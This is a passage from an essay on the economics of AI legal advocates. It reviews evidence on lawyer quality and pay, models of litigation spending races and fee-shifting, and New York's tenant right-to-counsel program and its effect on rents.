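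Public defenders have also done better than appointed lawyers elsewhere, though by less. In *Make or Buy?*, Shem-Tov compared San Francisco co-defendants who had different kinds of lawyers, and found that public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22% and the length of sentences by 10%. Iyengar (2007) found that public defenders in the federal courts reduced expected sentences by 16%, compared with 31% in Philadelphia. Anderson and Heaton suggest that the effect may be larger in Philadelphia because lawyers matter more in murder cases and because the city paid appointed lawyers flat fees, while federal courts pay them by the hour.

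### Lawyers with the same pay and support

Comparing lawyers within one office comes closer to isolating talent, because they have similar pay and support. Abrams and Yoon studied the work of 76 public defenders in Las Vegas in 11,866 felony cases that began between 2003 and 2005. The office assigned lawyers to hearing dates months in advance, before anyone knew which defendants would appear.

Overall, 39% of defendants went to jail or prison. The rate was 14 points lower for clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile, who did better than nine tenths of the office, than for clients of one at the 10th. The true gap may well be smaller. The lawyers averaged only 156 cases each, so luck alone would put about 10 points between those percentiles even if all 76 were equally good. Abrams and Yoon's tests do rule out luck as the whole explanation. (The article gives two very different figures for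 the matching gap in sentence length, 1.2 months and 5.8 months, so neither is much use.)

Lawyers with ten more years in the office got their clients sentences that were 17% shorter on average, but the ranking of their law school made no detectable difference. Hispanic lawyers got the shortest sentences, and their advantage was largest with Hispanic clients, perhaps partly because they shared a language. In a second paper, *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment*, Abrams and Yoon (2008) found that adding the lawyer's identity to the facts of the case and the defendant doubled the share of the variation in sentences they could explain.

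In *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026) studied 180 private lawyers whom Travis County, Texas, appointed by rotation to defend people accused of minor crimes. To account for luck, they adjusted each lawyer's estimated quality toward the average, most of all for lawyers with few cases. About 53% of the charges were dismissed. Having a lawyer at the 90th percentile of quality instead of the 10th raised the chance of dismissal by 6 percentage points.

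The spread was wider for Black defendants, at about 10 points. They benefited more from the best lawyers mainly in cases with more legal ambiguity, which makes sense because a good argument has little effect when the law and facts are clear.

In Travis County, unlike Las Vegas, the better lawyers had less experience, and they were less likely to have attended a top law school. Race, experience and law school together explained only 8% of the variation in quality. Clients who choose a lawyer by résumé may therefore pay more without getting a better one, which limits the advantage money can buy.

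### The same lawyers under different pay

Money can buy effort more reliably. In 2017, North Carolina began paying appointed lawyers in six counties a flat fee per case instead of an hourly rate. The state set the fees so that a lawyer's expected income would stay about the same, but lawyers no longer earned anything for an extra hour of work. *Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense* (Lee, 2021) compared these counties with others that kept hourly pay.

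The share of defendants convicted rose by 4.7 points, or 11%, and the share sent to jail or prison rose by 4.6 points, or 37%. Lawyers reported spending 11% fewer hours on each case and were 36% more likely to finish a case on the day they first met the client. Lee found no significant change in which lawyers took the cases, so the harm probably came mainly from the same lawyers working less. The rise in convictions is nearly as large as the 6-point gap in dismissals between strong and weak lawyers in Travis County, although the courts and outcomes differ.

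Two other studies suggest that pay matters. Mikdash and colleagues report that Landon (2024) found that a statewide cut in lawyers' hourly pay reduced the chance of dismissal by 5.5% and raised the chance of incarceration by 6.5%. They also report that Agan, Freedman and Owens (2021) found that defendants who hired their own lawyers did better than those with court-appointed lawyers. Agan and her colleagues concluded that this was more likely because lawyers had weaker incentives to work hard on appointed cases than because worse lawyers took those cases.

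Against this, Lee cites a study of South Carolina by Schwall (2018). Lawyers there cut their hours by 48% after a switch to flat-fee contracts, but Schwall found no effect on defendants' outcomes, so extra hours apparently don't always help.

In 2015 and 2016, Philadelphia's Defender Association began keeping the same lawyer on less serious felony cases when a trial was postponed, instead of passing the defendant to whoever was in the courtroom next. Legal scholars and the American Bar Association strongly favor such continuity, but Abrams and Goonetilleke (2025), in *Assembly-Line Public Defense*, found no evidence that it reduced convictions or time behind bars. An AI advocate's perfect memory of a client's case might therefore help less than one would expect. However, the change was only partial, and overworked lawyers may not have been able to make use of it.

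No study cleanly separates how much of a better lawyer's advantage comes from talent and how much from resources. A percentage would be misleading, but pay, time and support seem to matter at least as much as talent. That is encouraging for AI advocates, which can read every document in a file for very little money. But an AI company that charges a flat monthly price has an incentive like that of the North Carolina lawyers, because any extra computing it uses on a customer's case reduces its profit.

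### The advantages of going to court often

The defendants in these studies all faced prosecutors, who are in court every day. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the law professor Marc Galanter argued that this kind of familiarity is a large part of why wealthy parties tend to win. He contrasted repeat players, such as banks and insurers, with one-shotters, who rarely deal with the legal system. Epp points out in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"* that Galanter both predicted that parties with more resources would generally do better and attributed this to their being more likely to be repeat players.

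A landlord who files fifty evictions a year has some simple advantages, such as ready forms, knowledge of the judge's habits and a specialist to call, so each new case takes little preparation. A tenant has to learn everything for a single case. A lawyer can supply much of the experience the tenant lacks, because lawyers go to court repeatedly even when their clients don't.

A repeat player can also give up money in one case to get a better rule for later ones. Suppose an insurance policy contains an unclear clause, and an appeals court ruling against the insurer would cost it $1,000 on each of 500 other claims. A policyholder with an excellent case is claiming $10,000. The insurer can afford to offer her the full amount, because avoiding the ruling could save it $500,000. She accepts, because she would gain nothing more from a precedent. The insurer can then fight someone with a weaker case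 over the same clause, and may win a ruling that helps it against everyone else.

The insurer and the policyholder in this example could both have excellent lawyers, and hers would still be right to recommend the settlement, because a lawyer's duty is to the client, not to 500 strangers.

### Who wins on appeal

Appeals courts are convenient for testing Galanter's prediction because they publish their decisions. Wheeler and colleagues (1987) examined 16 state supreme courts from 1870 to 1970. According to *Do the Haves Come Out Ahead Over Time?*, a study of the federal appeals courts, Wheeler's results fit the prediction, but the repeat players' advantage was modest.

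Szmer and Songer, in *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, combined statistics on federal appeals with interviews with more than 60 judges. They found that repeat players hire better lawyers and that these lawyers independently contribute to their success. The federal government had the largest advantage, but other wealthy parties also had one. Giving both sides equally good advocates should therefore remove part of the advantage.

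These win rates are hard to interpret because appealed cases aren't a random sample. An insurer that settles every case it expects to lose will win most of the rest, even with mediocre lawyers. But if both sides can predict outcomes well, they will settle the clear cases and litigate the close ones, which can make very unequal parties look evenly matched. The gap between them could be modest on appeal but much larger in settlements.

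The same problem affects attempts to rank lawyers by results. Lat's *Even Superstar Supreme Court Litigators Can't Win Them All* describes a study by George, Yoon and Gulati of 4,599 lawyers who argued for private parties before the US Supreme Court between 1970 and 2023. The most experienced lawyers won only slightly more often than those with some experience. This could mean that extra expertise brings diminishing returns once both lawyers are good, or that the most experienced lawyers take harder cases.

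Law firms are even harder to rank. Abrams and Yoon note that the AmLaw 100, a well-known ranking, orders firms by revenue, which measures what clients pay rather than what they get. A ranking by court results would leave out most settlements and could not easily separate firms with good lawyers from firms with good clients. A firm's high fees are therefore weak evidence that it wins cases others would lose.

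Court results also reflect only part of a party's power. *A Classic at 25*, a retrospective on Galanter's article, argues that success in court has relatively little to do with why wealthy parties do so well in society. For example, an employer with many applicants to choose from may never need to win a lawsuit to get the contract it wants.

### What equally good advocates would change

The example of the consumer with the $10,000 claim gives a rough idea of how much unequal advocates could matter. The settlement was $4,500 without AI and $5,850 when both sides had cheap, equally good AI advocates. If the firm's advocate were better and lowered the consumer's chance of winning by 6 percentage points, the size of the gap between strong and weak lawyers in Travis County, the settlement would be $5,250, still more than without AI. A 16-point drop, as large as the effect on life sentences in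 Philadelphia, would reduce the settlement to $4,250, less than if neither side had AI.

Criminal cases are an imperfect guide to consumer claims, but the comparison suggests that ordinary differences in skill would leave most people with a net gain. A gap like Philadelphia's, where one side has a well-funded team and the other has a lawyer with little reason to prepare, could eliminate that gain.

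Equally good AI advocates would remove much of the Philadelphia gap. They could prepare every case thoroughly, check each other's theories and speak the client's language. They would also give one-shotters most of the experience that repeat players have with forms, procedures and judges. But a defendant would still need someone to knock on doors and find witnesses. Repeat players would also keep their private records of past settlements, one of their most important advantages according to Engstrom and Engstrom's *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field*.

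The insurer would also keep its interest in the rule. A good advocate could tell the policyholder that avoiding a ruling is worth far more than $10,000 to the insurer, so she might hold out for $15,000. That would help her, but the other 500 policyholders would still have no ruling.

Advicenow's *Why the "haves" come out ahead*, a summary of Galanter's essay, says he asked whether the have-nots could achieve reform by acting together. AI advocates might make this easier. The other policyholders' advocates could find one another and offer her a total of $25,000, say $50 from each policyholder, to refuse the settlement and go to court. But a favorable ruling would benefit everyone with the same clause, whether or not they had paid, so many would leave the paying to others. The insurer would bear the whole cost of losing, so it has no such difficulty deciding to pay.

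## Does cheaper legal work end the spending race or speed it up?

Two equally good advocates still have to decide how much work to do on a case. When both sides of the $10,000 consumer claim got AI, their court costs fell by 90%, assuming they did the same legal work as before. They could instead spend as much as before and do ten times the work, in which case the expense of a trial would deter each side as much as it did without AI.

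Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, expect something like this unless the legal system changes its rules. They distinguish the outputs of legal work, such as briefs and motions, from the outcomes clients want, such as a won case. AI makes outputs cheaper. But winning depends on doing better than the other side, so if both sides produce more, each may need more work to get the same outcome. (Work that has no opponent, such as planning an estate, doesn't have this problem.)

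### A model of the race

In 1980, the economist Gordon Tullock published a model of contests in which each side's chance of winning depends on its effort relative to its opponent's. He thought that lawsuits waste resources in much the same way as lobbying, according to *Gordon Tullock's Critique of Common Law*, because both sides spend money fighting over something that already exists. In the simplest version, where x₁ and x₂ are the two sides' efforts:

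**side 1's chance of winning = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)**

Suppose the case is worth V to whoever wins it, and a unit of effort, such as an hour of research or a page of argument, costs side 1 c₁ and side 2 c₂. Each side will add effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in through a better chance of winning. If the sides put in x₁ and x₂ units, that happens for side 1 when V·x₂/(x₁+x₂)² = c₁ and for side 2 when V·x₁/(x₁+x₂)² = c₂.

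Dividing one condition by the other gives x₁/x₂ = c₂/c₁, so a side whose work costs four times as much does a quarter as much of it. Adding the two conditions gives x₁ + x₂ = V/(c₁+c₂). Together these imply:

**side 1's chance of winning = c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)**

**each side's spending = V·c₁·c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)²**

Both sides spend the same amount, but the side with lower costs gets more work for its money. The table shows the results for a case worth 100.

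| Situation | Side 1's chance | Each side's spending | Total work produced | Side 1's average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs (1 and 1) | 50% | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Side 1's costs are four times higher (4 and 1) | 20% | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| AI then makes both sides ten times cheaper (0.4 and 0.1) | 20% | 16 | 200 | 4 |
| AI instead removes only side 1's handicap (1 and 1) | 50% | 25 | 50 | 25 |

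When AI makes legal work ten times cheaper for both sides, they spend as much as before and the judge has ten times as much to read. Each side's odds of winning stay the same, because the odds depend on the ratio of the two sides' costs, and the extra work on one side cancels out the extra work on the other.

When AI removes only the handicap, the result is fairer and more expensive. Side 1 spends 25 instead of 16, but its average gain after costs rises from 4 to 25, while Side 2's falls from 64 to 25. Together, the two sides now spend half of what the case is worth, up from about a third. In this model, higher legal bills can be a sign that bargaining power has become more equal.

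Spending rises because the case has become closer. Katz (1988), in *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure*, analyzed a more general model and found that an extra argument is most likely to change the result when the odds are near even. He also found that the favorite does more work in response to more work by the underdog, but the underdog cuts back when the favorite does more.

Giving everyone an AI advocate would have some of both effects. It would mostly remove a handicap for a tenant who could never afford a lawyer and faces a landlord who always has one. If two companies already have good lawyers, AI would mostly lower legal costs for both.

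Equal costs don't guarantee equal odds, because one side may have more at stake. Katz shows that higher stakes have the same effect on the odds as lower costs. For example, an insurer might stand to lose four times what the policyholder would gain, because other claims depend on the ruling. The policyholder's chance of winning would then be 20%, even if both had the same AI. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) calls this a difference in motivation, as opposed to strength.

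The rule that equal savings leave the odds unchanged has an exception in Katz's model, where a fall in both sides' costs favors the side that runs out of useful work more slowly. A consumer with a receipt and three emails will soon have nothing left to analyze, while a firm with thousands of similar cases on file can keep finding useful material. Cheap AI could therefore widen the gap between them even if both pay the same price for it.

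### How much a lead in effort counts

The simple formula assumes that a side doing twice as much work as its opponent is twice as likely to win. In some disputes a lead in effort should matter less than that, and in others more. Economists allow for this by raising each side's effort to a power r, which measures how decisive effort is:

**side 1's chance of winning = x₁ʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ)**

If r is 0, effort makes no difference and each side wins half the time. If r is 0.5, a side with four times its opponent's costs wins 33% of the time instead of 20%, and each side spends 11 instead of 16. With equal costs, each side spends 12.5 instead of 25. Lower decisiveness therefore improves the weaker side's chances and reduces what both sides spend.

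High decisiveness can make the weaker side give up. If r is 1.5, the same calculation gives the side with the handicap an 11% chance of winning, but it would lose money on average by fighting. If AI removed the handicap, the case would be worth fighting, and each side would spend 37.5. The weaker side would then have a real chance of winning, which it lacked before AI, even though the result would look like a spending race that AI started.

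In this model, making legal work ten times cheaper for both sides doesn't change their odds of winning or how much they spend, whatever the value of r, as long as both choose to fight.

### Hiring a lawyer as a prisoner's dilemma

Some of the best evidence on this kind of spending race comes from pay disputes in New Jersey. When a town and its police officers or firefighters couldn't agree on a raise, each side proposed a figure, and an arbitrator had to pick one of the two. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) covers 814 of these cases from 1978 to 1995. The table shows how often the employer won.

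| | Union has no lawyer | Union has a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Employer has no lawyer | 41% | 19% |
| Employer has a lawyer | 71% | 45% |

Having the only lawyer was a big advantage, but when both sides had one, the employer won about as often as when neither did. (The difference between 41% and 45% is not statistically significant.) Whenever the gain from having the only lawyer exceeds the lawyer's fee, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by hiring a lawyer whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither hired one.

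In New Jersey, a lawyer shifted the raise that arbitrators preferred by more than two percentage points in the client's favor. Lawyers charged about $5,000 to a union and up to $15,000 to an employer, so hiring one was worth the fee even for a group of five to ten employees. Both sides had lawyers in 30% of cases in 1978 and in 67% of cases from 1990 to 1995.

These lawyers could choose their cases, which may exaggerate their effect. Ashenfelter and colleagues think this is less of a problem in pay disputes, where a lawyer can improve a weak case by persuading the client to propose a more reasonable figure. They found similar patterns in disputes over firings and child custody, although fathers who hire lawyers may simply want custody more than fathers who don't.

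In a court arbitration program in Pittsburgh, plaintiffs received 60% of what they claimed when neither side had a lawyer and 65% when both did. After paying a lawyer the usual third of the award, a plaintiff would keep 43% of the claim, and so would have been better off if neither side had hired one. But plaintiffs without a lawyer received only 24% when the defendant had one.

If an AI advocate were as good as these lawyers and cost almost nothing, this dilemma would be more common but less harmful. Nearly everyone would get one, because the gain would nearly always exceed the price, but they would waste little money. In Pittsburgh, plaintiffs could have kept the whole 65%.

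This assumes that a party either has an advocate or doesn't. Ashenfelter and colleagues also consider the case where spending more on an advocate brings a bigger advantage. Each party then keeps spending until the last dollar brings in only a dollar, as in Tullock's contest. A low price for the first hour of work then no longer keeps the total bill low.

Lawyers may also have helped both sides. In the first six years, employers with lawyers proposed raises more than half a percentage point higher, perhaps because the lawyers told them what an arbitrator would consider reasonable. This effect later disappeared, but realistic advice from an AI advocate could also make disputes easier to settle.

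### What happened when documents went digital

American lawsuits could have become much cheaper when records went digital. Before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery, and searching a computer is faster than searching a warehouse. But companies also began to keep far more records, which gave opponents more to ask for. Curl and colleagues cite estimates that discovery still makes up a third to a half of litigation costs in cases that use it, and that parties hand over more than a thousand pages for each page shown at trial.

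Curl and colleagues also cite a survey in which Fortune 200 companies reported that their average litigation costs rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, counting only cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees. Part of that 74% increase is inflation, and the companies may also have faced more or larger cases. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little evidence to say what digital records did to costs, but the figures do show that better search tools didn't stop large companies' legal bills from rising.

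Some of this spending is meant to hurt the opponent rather than persuade the judge. A party can request far more documents than it needs, or hide important documents among thousands of irrelevant pages. In the contest model, doubling the opponent's costs in an even case cuts its chance of winning from half to a third. AI could automate such tactics. In *LegalSim* (2025), a simulation of litigation between AI agents, repeated document requests raised the opponent's costs and gave settlement offers more force. But the opponent can also use AI to read the documents, so each unnecessary request should do less damage.

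Engstrom and Gelbach (2020) are more optimistic about costs. In *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, they expect software that picks out relevant documents to steadily reduce the total cost of discovery and narrow the difference between the two sides' costs.

Discovery often costs the company more because it holds most of the documents. Plaintiffs can use that cost to extract a settlement whether their claims are weak or good, and cheaper discovery would take away this leverage in both cases. Engstrom and Gelbach also worry that information gaps will grow if wealthy parties have better tools for research and predicting case outcomes.

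### When the loser pays both lawyers

In American courts each side usually pays its own lawyer, while in England the loser usually pays for both. The English rule seems to favor a poor person with a strong case, who can expect to get their costs back, but it can also make the spending race much worse. Each extra dollar a party spends on legal work adds to what it will owe if it loses, but also makes losing less likely.

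In the simplest contest with equal costs, these two effects cancel exactly. Side 1 pays x₁ + x₂ if it loses, and its chance of losing is x₂/(x₁+x₂), so its average bill is x₂ however much work it does. Side 2's average bill is likewise x₁, so neither side has a reason to stop adding work.

If effort is less decisive, the race does end under the English rule, but at a much higher level of spending than under the American rule. When r is 0.5 and the case is worth 100, each side spends 12.5 under the American rule and 50 under the English rule, where their combined spending equals the full value of the case. Farmer and Pecorino (1999) found in *Legal Expenditure as a Rent-Seeking Game* that the desirability of fee-shifting is "very sensitive" to decisiveness.

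Real courts can prevent the worst of this by refusing to make the loser pay for everything. Strom (2026) reports in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* that a federal judge in California recently ordered a man who had represented himself with AI's help to pay more than $66,000 of his opponent's legal fees, after finding that he had litigated in bad faith. The opponent's lawyers had asked for more than $210,000. This was a penalty rather than ordinary fee-shifting, but it shows that a party with a free AI advocate can still owe the other side's fees, and someone with little money has more to fear from that than a company does.

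### Legal bills since AI arrived

Legal bills in the United States have kept rising. The average large or midsize law firm raised its hourly rates by 7.3% in 2025 and billed 1.9% more hours, according to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026). Firms also spent 9.7% more on technology. Law firm revenue rose 12.4% in the first half of 2026, with record rate increases, according to Law360's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* (2026).

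This doesn't show that AI raised the bills. Thomson Reuters attributes the demand in 2025 mainly to trade wars and changes in regulation. Many clients responded by moving routine work to firms that charged about 40% less.

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, explain how AI could raise top firms' prices while making legal work cheaper elsewhere. If AI helps cheaper firms do routine work well, the most price-sensitive clients will leave the top firms, which can then charge the remaining clients more. This fits the data for 2025, when revenue at the 100 largest firms grew by 13%, while hours barely rose at the 50 of those firms in Thomson Reuters' sample. But clients were moving work between firms long before generative AI, and the data can't show how much AI contributed.

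Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that publishes tests of legal AI, found that households are also spending more on legal services. Inflation-adjusted spending in 2025 was 12.1% above its 2010s trend, but it was already 8.7% above trend in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't explain most of the rise. Still, people don't seem to be replacing paid lawyers with AI on a large scale, even though many more now go to federal court without a lawyer.

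How lawyers charge affects who gets the savings. A lawyer who bills by the hour and finishes a brief in half the time loses income unless they raise their rate or find more work. *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes a survey which found that, among small and midsize firms, those that bill only by the hour outnumber those that charge only flat fees by nearly five to one, and that flat fees became less common over the past year. *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes two other industry reports, both from October 2026, with opposing findings. The software company Clio found that AI was raising billable hours, while its competitor Everlaw found that companies' own legal departments were using AI to cut spending on outside lawyers.

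The most direct sign of a spending race comes from lawyers who defend employers. One told Strom that a claim from a person using AI without a lawyer costs about 10% to 15% more to defend than a typical employment claim. These claimants demand larger settlements, file more motions and fight harder over documents. Another defense lawyer described getting replies to her filings within an hour. She said plaintiffs' lawyers have traditionally filed only the motions they thought would work, because each one took time.

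The contest model predicts this when the weaker side's costs fall. But the figure is one lawyer's estimate, and defense lawyers are more likely to remember exhausting cases than ones that settled quickly.

None of these figures compares the cost of the same case with and without AI, so they can't settle the question. AI is also improving quickly. Zhang and colleagues report that on one demanding test of legal work, the share of tasks the best AI system completed in full rose from about 7% in May 2026 to 25% in October. Bills from 2025 are therefore weak evidence of what will happen when AI can handle most of a case by itself.

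### Where the simple model goes wrong

Katz's model and the simple version here both leave out settlement, which is how most lawsuits end. Parties who settle early avoid most of the spending, but what they would expect to spend at trial still affects the settlement amount. Suppose the consumer and the firm contest the $10,000 claim with equal costs for legal work, and the consumer's bargaining weight is 0.3 as before. Each would spend $2,500 at trial, and they settle for $4,000. Making legal work ten times cheaper for both leaves the settlement at $4,000, because a trial would still cost each side $2,500. If the same legal work had cost the consumer four times as much as the firm, the settlement would have been only $1,360, so equalizing the costs would gain the consumer $2,640.

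The earlier argument that cheap advocates push settlements toward the expected judgment therefore holds only if the parties' total costs fall, not just the price of each page of legal work.

Total costs will fall if judges stop rewarding extra work. Courts already limit the length of many filings, and a judge has limited time to read them. If cheap AI lets both sides do all the work a judge will consider, doing more won't help either side. Some evidence suggests that quantity alone achieves little. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found that complaints with signs of AI writing contained more citations than others but were more likely to end in dismissal, perhaps because AI also makes it easier to file weak cases.

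The simple model also leaves out the merits, so a good case and a terrible one have the same odds if both sides do the same work. Katz's version adds the merits as arguments that one side has before any research. The table applies this version to a case worth 100, with effort as decisive as in the simple model.

| Claimant's chance if both sides do equal work | Claimant's costs four times higher: chance of winning | Each side's spending | Equal costs: chance of winning | Each side's spending |
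|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (strong case) | 69% | 21 | 90% | 9 |
| 50% (even case) | 20% | 16 | 50% | 25 |
| 10% (weak case) | 3% | 3 | 10% | 9 |

When a claimant has a strong case, removing the handicap improves the odds of winning and cuts spending by more than half. The firm could hope to win by outworking a claimant who had trouble presenting the case, but it has much less reason to fight one who can present it well. If most people who now go without an advocate have strong cases, AI could make disputes fairer and cheaper.

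AI would make weak cases more expensive for firms. A firm that fights one would lose 19 on average, including its own legal costs, compared with about 5 when the claimant had the handicap. The firm would therefore have reason to pay more to settle claims it would probably win in court.

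## How do landlords, employers and insurers respond when everyone is represented?

A firm that has to pay more to settle claims can try to recover the money by raising its prices, choosing its customers more carefully or rewriting its contracts. The eviction lotteries were too small to provoke these responses. If every tenant has an advocate, though, any lease may cost more to enforce, and landlords may pass some of that cost on to tenants who never go to court.

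### Rents on either side of a border

New York's program of free lawyers for tenants is a good test because it was large enough to affect the rental market and reached some zip codes before others. Collinson and colleagues used listings from StreetEasy, a rental website, to compare apartments near the border between a zip code that had the program and a neighboring one that didn't yet have it. If asking rents rose by $80 on the covered side and $50 on the other side, for example, the estimated effect of the program would be $30. Rents on the two sides can start at different levels, but the estimate depends on the assumption that they would have moved in parallel without the program, as they did in the years before it began.

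In the first year, the program raised asking rents by $6 to $17 a month, depending on the method. In the second year, the increase was $22 to $38, or 0.9% to 1.6% of the average asking rent of $2,362. The increase remained in versions that left out uncovered apartments within 250 meters of the border, where tenants moving across the street could distort the comparison. It was larger in zip codes where landlords had filed more evictions, as one would expect if the cost of evictions caused it.

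*The Effect of Access to Council on Evictions*, an undated study of the same program, found no significant increase in rents. But it compared covered zip codes with uncovered ones, and that comparison could easily miss an effect of about 1%. The border study is more convincing on rents, and Collinson and colleagues found similar increases after Connecticut introduced free lawyers for tenants.

Some landlords seem to have left the rental market. The number of condominiums in covered areas rose by 2% to 3% by the second year, and permits for major alterations became more common, though they remained rare. But there is no sign that landlords became choosier about tenants. The credit scores of people moving into covered zip codes barely changed, and the data rule out an average rise of more than 3.3 points on a scale from 300 to 850. Landlords may already have been using all the information they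 had, which predicts poorly who will fall behind on rent. They could become choosier if prediction software improves.

### What the program was worth to tenants

Rents can rise without hurting tenants. If a lawyer's help is worth $20 a month to the average tenant and costs the landlord $20, a $20 rent increase leaves neither better nor worse off. Tenants may even benefit, because the help arrives when they have lost income and need it most. They lose if the program costs landlords more than it is worth to tenants and landlords pass on the difference. For example, a delayed eviction gives a tenant more time at home, but the landlord loses rent and pays for a longer court case.

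Collinson and colleagues first estimated the benefits, using the court results that Cassidy and Currie found. A lawyer lengthened the average case by 85 days and reduced the chance of a judgment against the tenant by 32 percentage points. But the program raised the share of tenants with a lawyer by only 12.4 percentage points, so for the average tenant facing eviction, it lengthened the case by about 11 days and reduced the chance of a judgment by about 4 points.

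Time in the apartment is worth roughly its rent. Avoiding a judgment prevents an estimated $3,200 in lost earnings and about 26 days in a homeless shelter. Most tenants don't face eviction in a given year, so these benefits look small when averaged over all tenants. They also have insurance value, because they come when a dollar is worth more to the tenant. Evicted tenants' quarterly earnings had fallen by more than $2,000 in the year and a half before the landlord filed.

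The last step is to subtract the rent increase, using the lowest second-year estimate, just under $22. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many people moved or chose a smaller apartment, because a tenant who leaves over a small rent increase was almost indifferent about staying and so loses little by moving.

| Effect on the average tenant household | Dollars a month |
|---|---|
| More time at home and fewer judgments | +7.06 |
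| Insurance value | +2.08 |
| Higher rent | −21.09 |
| Total | −11.95 |

(The rent line is slightly below the full increase because tenants who default don't pay all of it.)

By this estimate, a program that greatly helped the tenants who got lawyers left the average tenant nearly $12 a month worse off. A family that keeps its home because of a lawyer gains far more than it pays in higher rent, but a family that never faces eviction pays the increase and gets only the reassurance that help would be available. The program therefore helped tenants in court partly at the expense of other tenants.

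### What would reverse the result

Tenants would break even if the benefits, including the insurance value, were 131% larger, or if the rent increase were about $9.50 instead of $22. The loss stays between $11.52 and $13.33 under different assumptions about how much tenants dislike risk. If the rent effect varies with each area's eviction rate, the loss grows to $33.20.

The rent estimate is the weakest part of the calculation. All four second-year estimates are statistically distinguishable from zero, but a $22 estimate can be so and still be compatible with a true effect of $9.50. The data also cover apartments on the market, while about half of New York's rental apartments have some form of rent regulation. If sitting tenants' rents rose less than asking rents, the average loss was smaller than calculated, at least at first. The evidence that rents went up is therefore good, but the evidence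 that tenants as a whole lost is only moderate.

A citywide program could turn out better or worse than one limited to certain zip codes. Tenants who expected to need a lawyer may have moved into the covered zip codes, and landlords there may have charged more to cover the extra risk. Covering the whole city would remove that reason to move. But a landlord can raise the rent more easily when nearby competitors face the same costs.

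Giving more tenants a lawyer would also increase the benefits. If the program had raised representation by 25 points with the same rent increase, tenants would have lost only $2.67 a month, and at 50 points they would have gained. AI advocates could reach nearly everyone, but the rent increase would probably grow too, because each additional advocate also imposes costs on a landlord. Whether tenants come out ahead depends on how much they gain for each dollar that landlords lose, and that ratio doesn't improve just because more tenants have help.

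The balance of costs and benefits could improve if AI provided a different kind of help. Collinson and colleagues roughly estimate that the program cost landlords at least $14 to $18 per tenant each month, while benefiting tenants by about $9. Some of the difference is legal fees and wasted time, which AI could reduce for both sides. An honest landlord loses very little money to an advocate that spots a mistake on the first day, but a lot to one that files every possible motion for delay.

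Legal aid groups gave an example of such a mistake at a city hearing in December 2025. A Manhattan tenant, Ms. G, couldn't get a lawyer because the program was short of staff, and she agreed to pay a debt she couldn't afford. She was close to eviction when another organization discovered that the federal housing subsidy program, not Ms. G, owed the money. Sorting this out took more than six unnecessary court appearances. An AI advocate that read the rent records at the start could have saved the tenant this trouble, and the landlord almost as much.

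### The case made by right-to-counsel advocates

Tenant groups describe the program's effect on rents very differently. The Right to Counsel Coalition's *RTC Coalition Testimony on Right to Counsel Implementation* (2025), submitted at the same hearing, credits the program with having "lowered rents" but gives no figures. This is certainly true for some tenants. In one case that began in 2016, a legal aid group proved that a landlord had fraudulently removed an apartment from rent regulation, and the court halved the rent and awarded the tenant almost $200,000. Tenants can win cases like that even if rents across the market rise slightly.

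Landlords may stop bringing bad cases when tenants have lawyers. *Frequently Asked Questions about Right to Counsel*, a campaign document from New York, predicted that landlords would drop frivolous cases once they started losing more often. That would help tenants who never need the lawyer and save landlords money. Pollock's chapter *Right to Counsel*, in a 2026 guide for housing advocates, reports that eviction filings fell by 40% in New York, 25% in Cleveland, 11% in Connecticut and 10% in San Francisco.

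Those falls could have other causes. NCCRC's *Tenant Right to Counsel*, a page by the national coalition that Pollock coordinates, cites a 49% drop in New York filings between 2017 and 2024, but the report behind that figure also credits laws against harassment and the stronger rent laws of 2019. Cassidy and Currie compared zip codes during the program's early years and found no significant effect on the number or type of cases. Deterrence may take longer to appear, but the better-controlled comparison doesn't support it so far.

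NCCRC's *Reaction to RAND op-ed in LA Times* (2024) answers an economist who warned that Los Angeles landlords might leave apartments empty while waiting for more financially secure tenants. The coalition replies that the economist is conceding how much power landlords have, and that many evictions are legally invalid. It points out that 76% of tenants in Los Angeles lose by default. The New York credit scores support the coalition on screening, but they can't show whether landlords kept apartments off the market.

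Supporters of a right to counsel also count benefits that the welfare estimate leaves out. The Right to Counsel Coalition cites a study that found access to a lawyer reduced adverse birth outcomes among mothers on Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes. Collinson and colleagues included lost earnings and homelessness but not health, children's schooling or savings to taxpayers. These benefits would cancel the loss if they were worth about $12 a month per tenant household, which is not an absurd amount.

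Finally, New York has never tested universal representation. The New York City Comptroller's *Evictions Up, Representation Down* reports that the share of tenants with a lawyer fell from 71% in the last quarter of fiscal year 2021 to 42% three years later, as the program expanded to the whole city. The legal aid groups say it was about a third by 2025. They receive an average of $4,100 per case and say they need more than $7,500. AI advocates would largely avoid this shortage and the similar one in Kansas City.

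### When every cover letter is good

Job applicants already have something close to universal AI assistance. A tailored cover letter used to take effort, so employers could learn something from an applicant's willingness to write one. The economist Michael Spence described this kind of signal in 1973.

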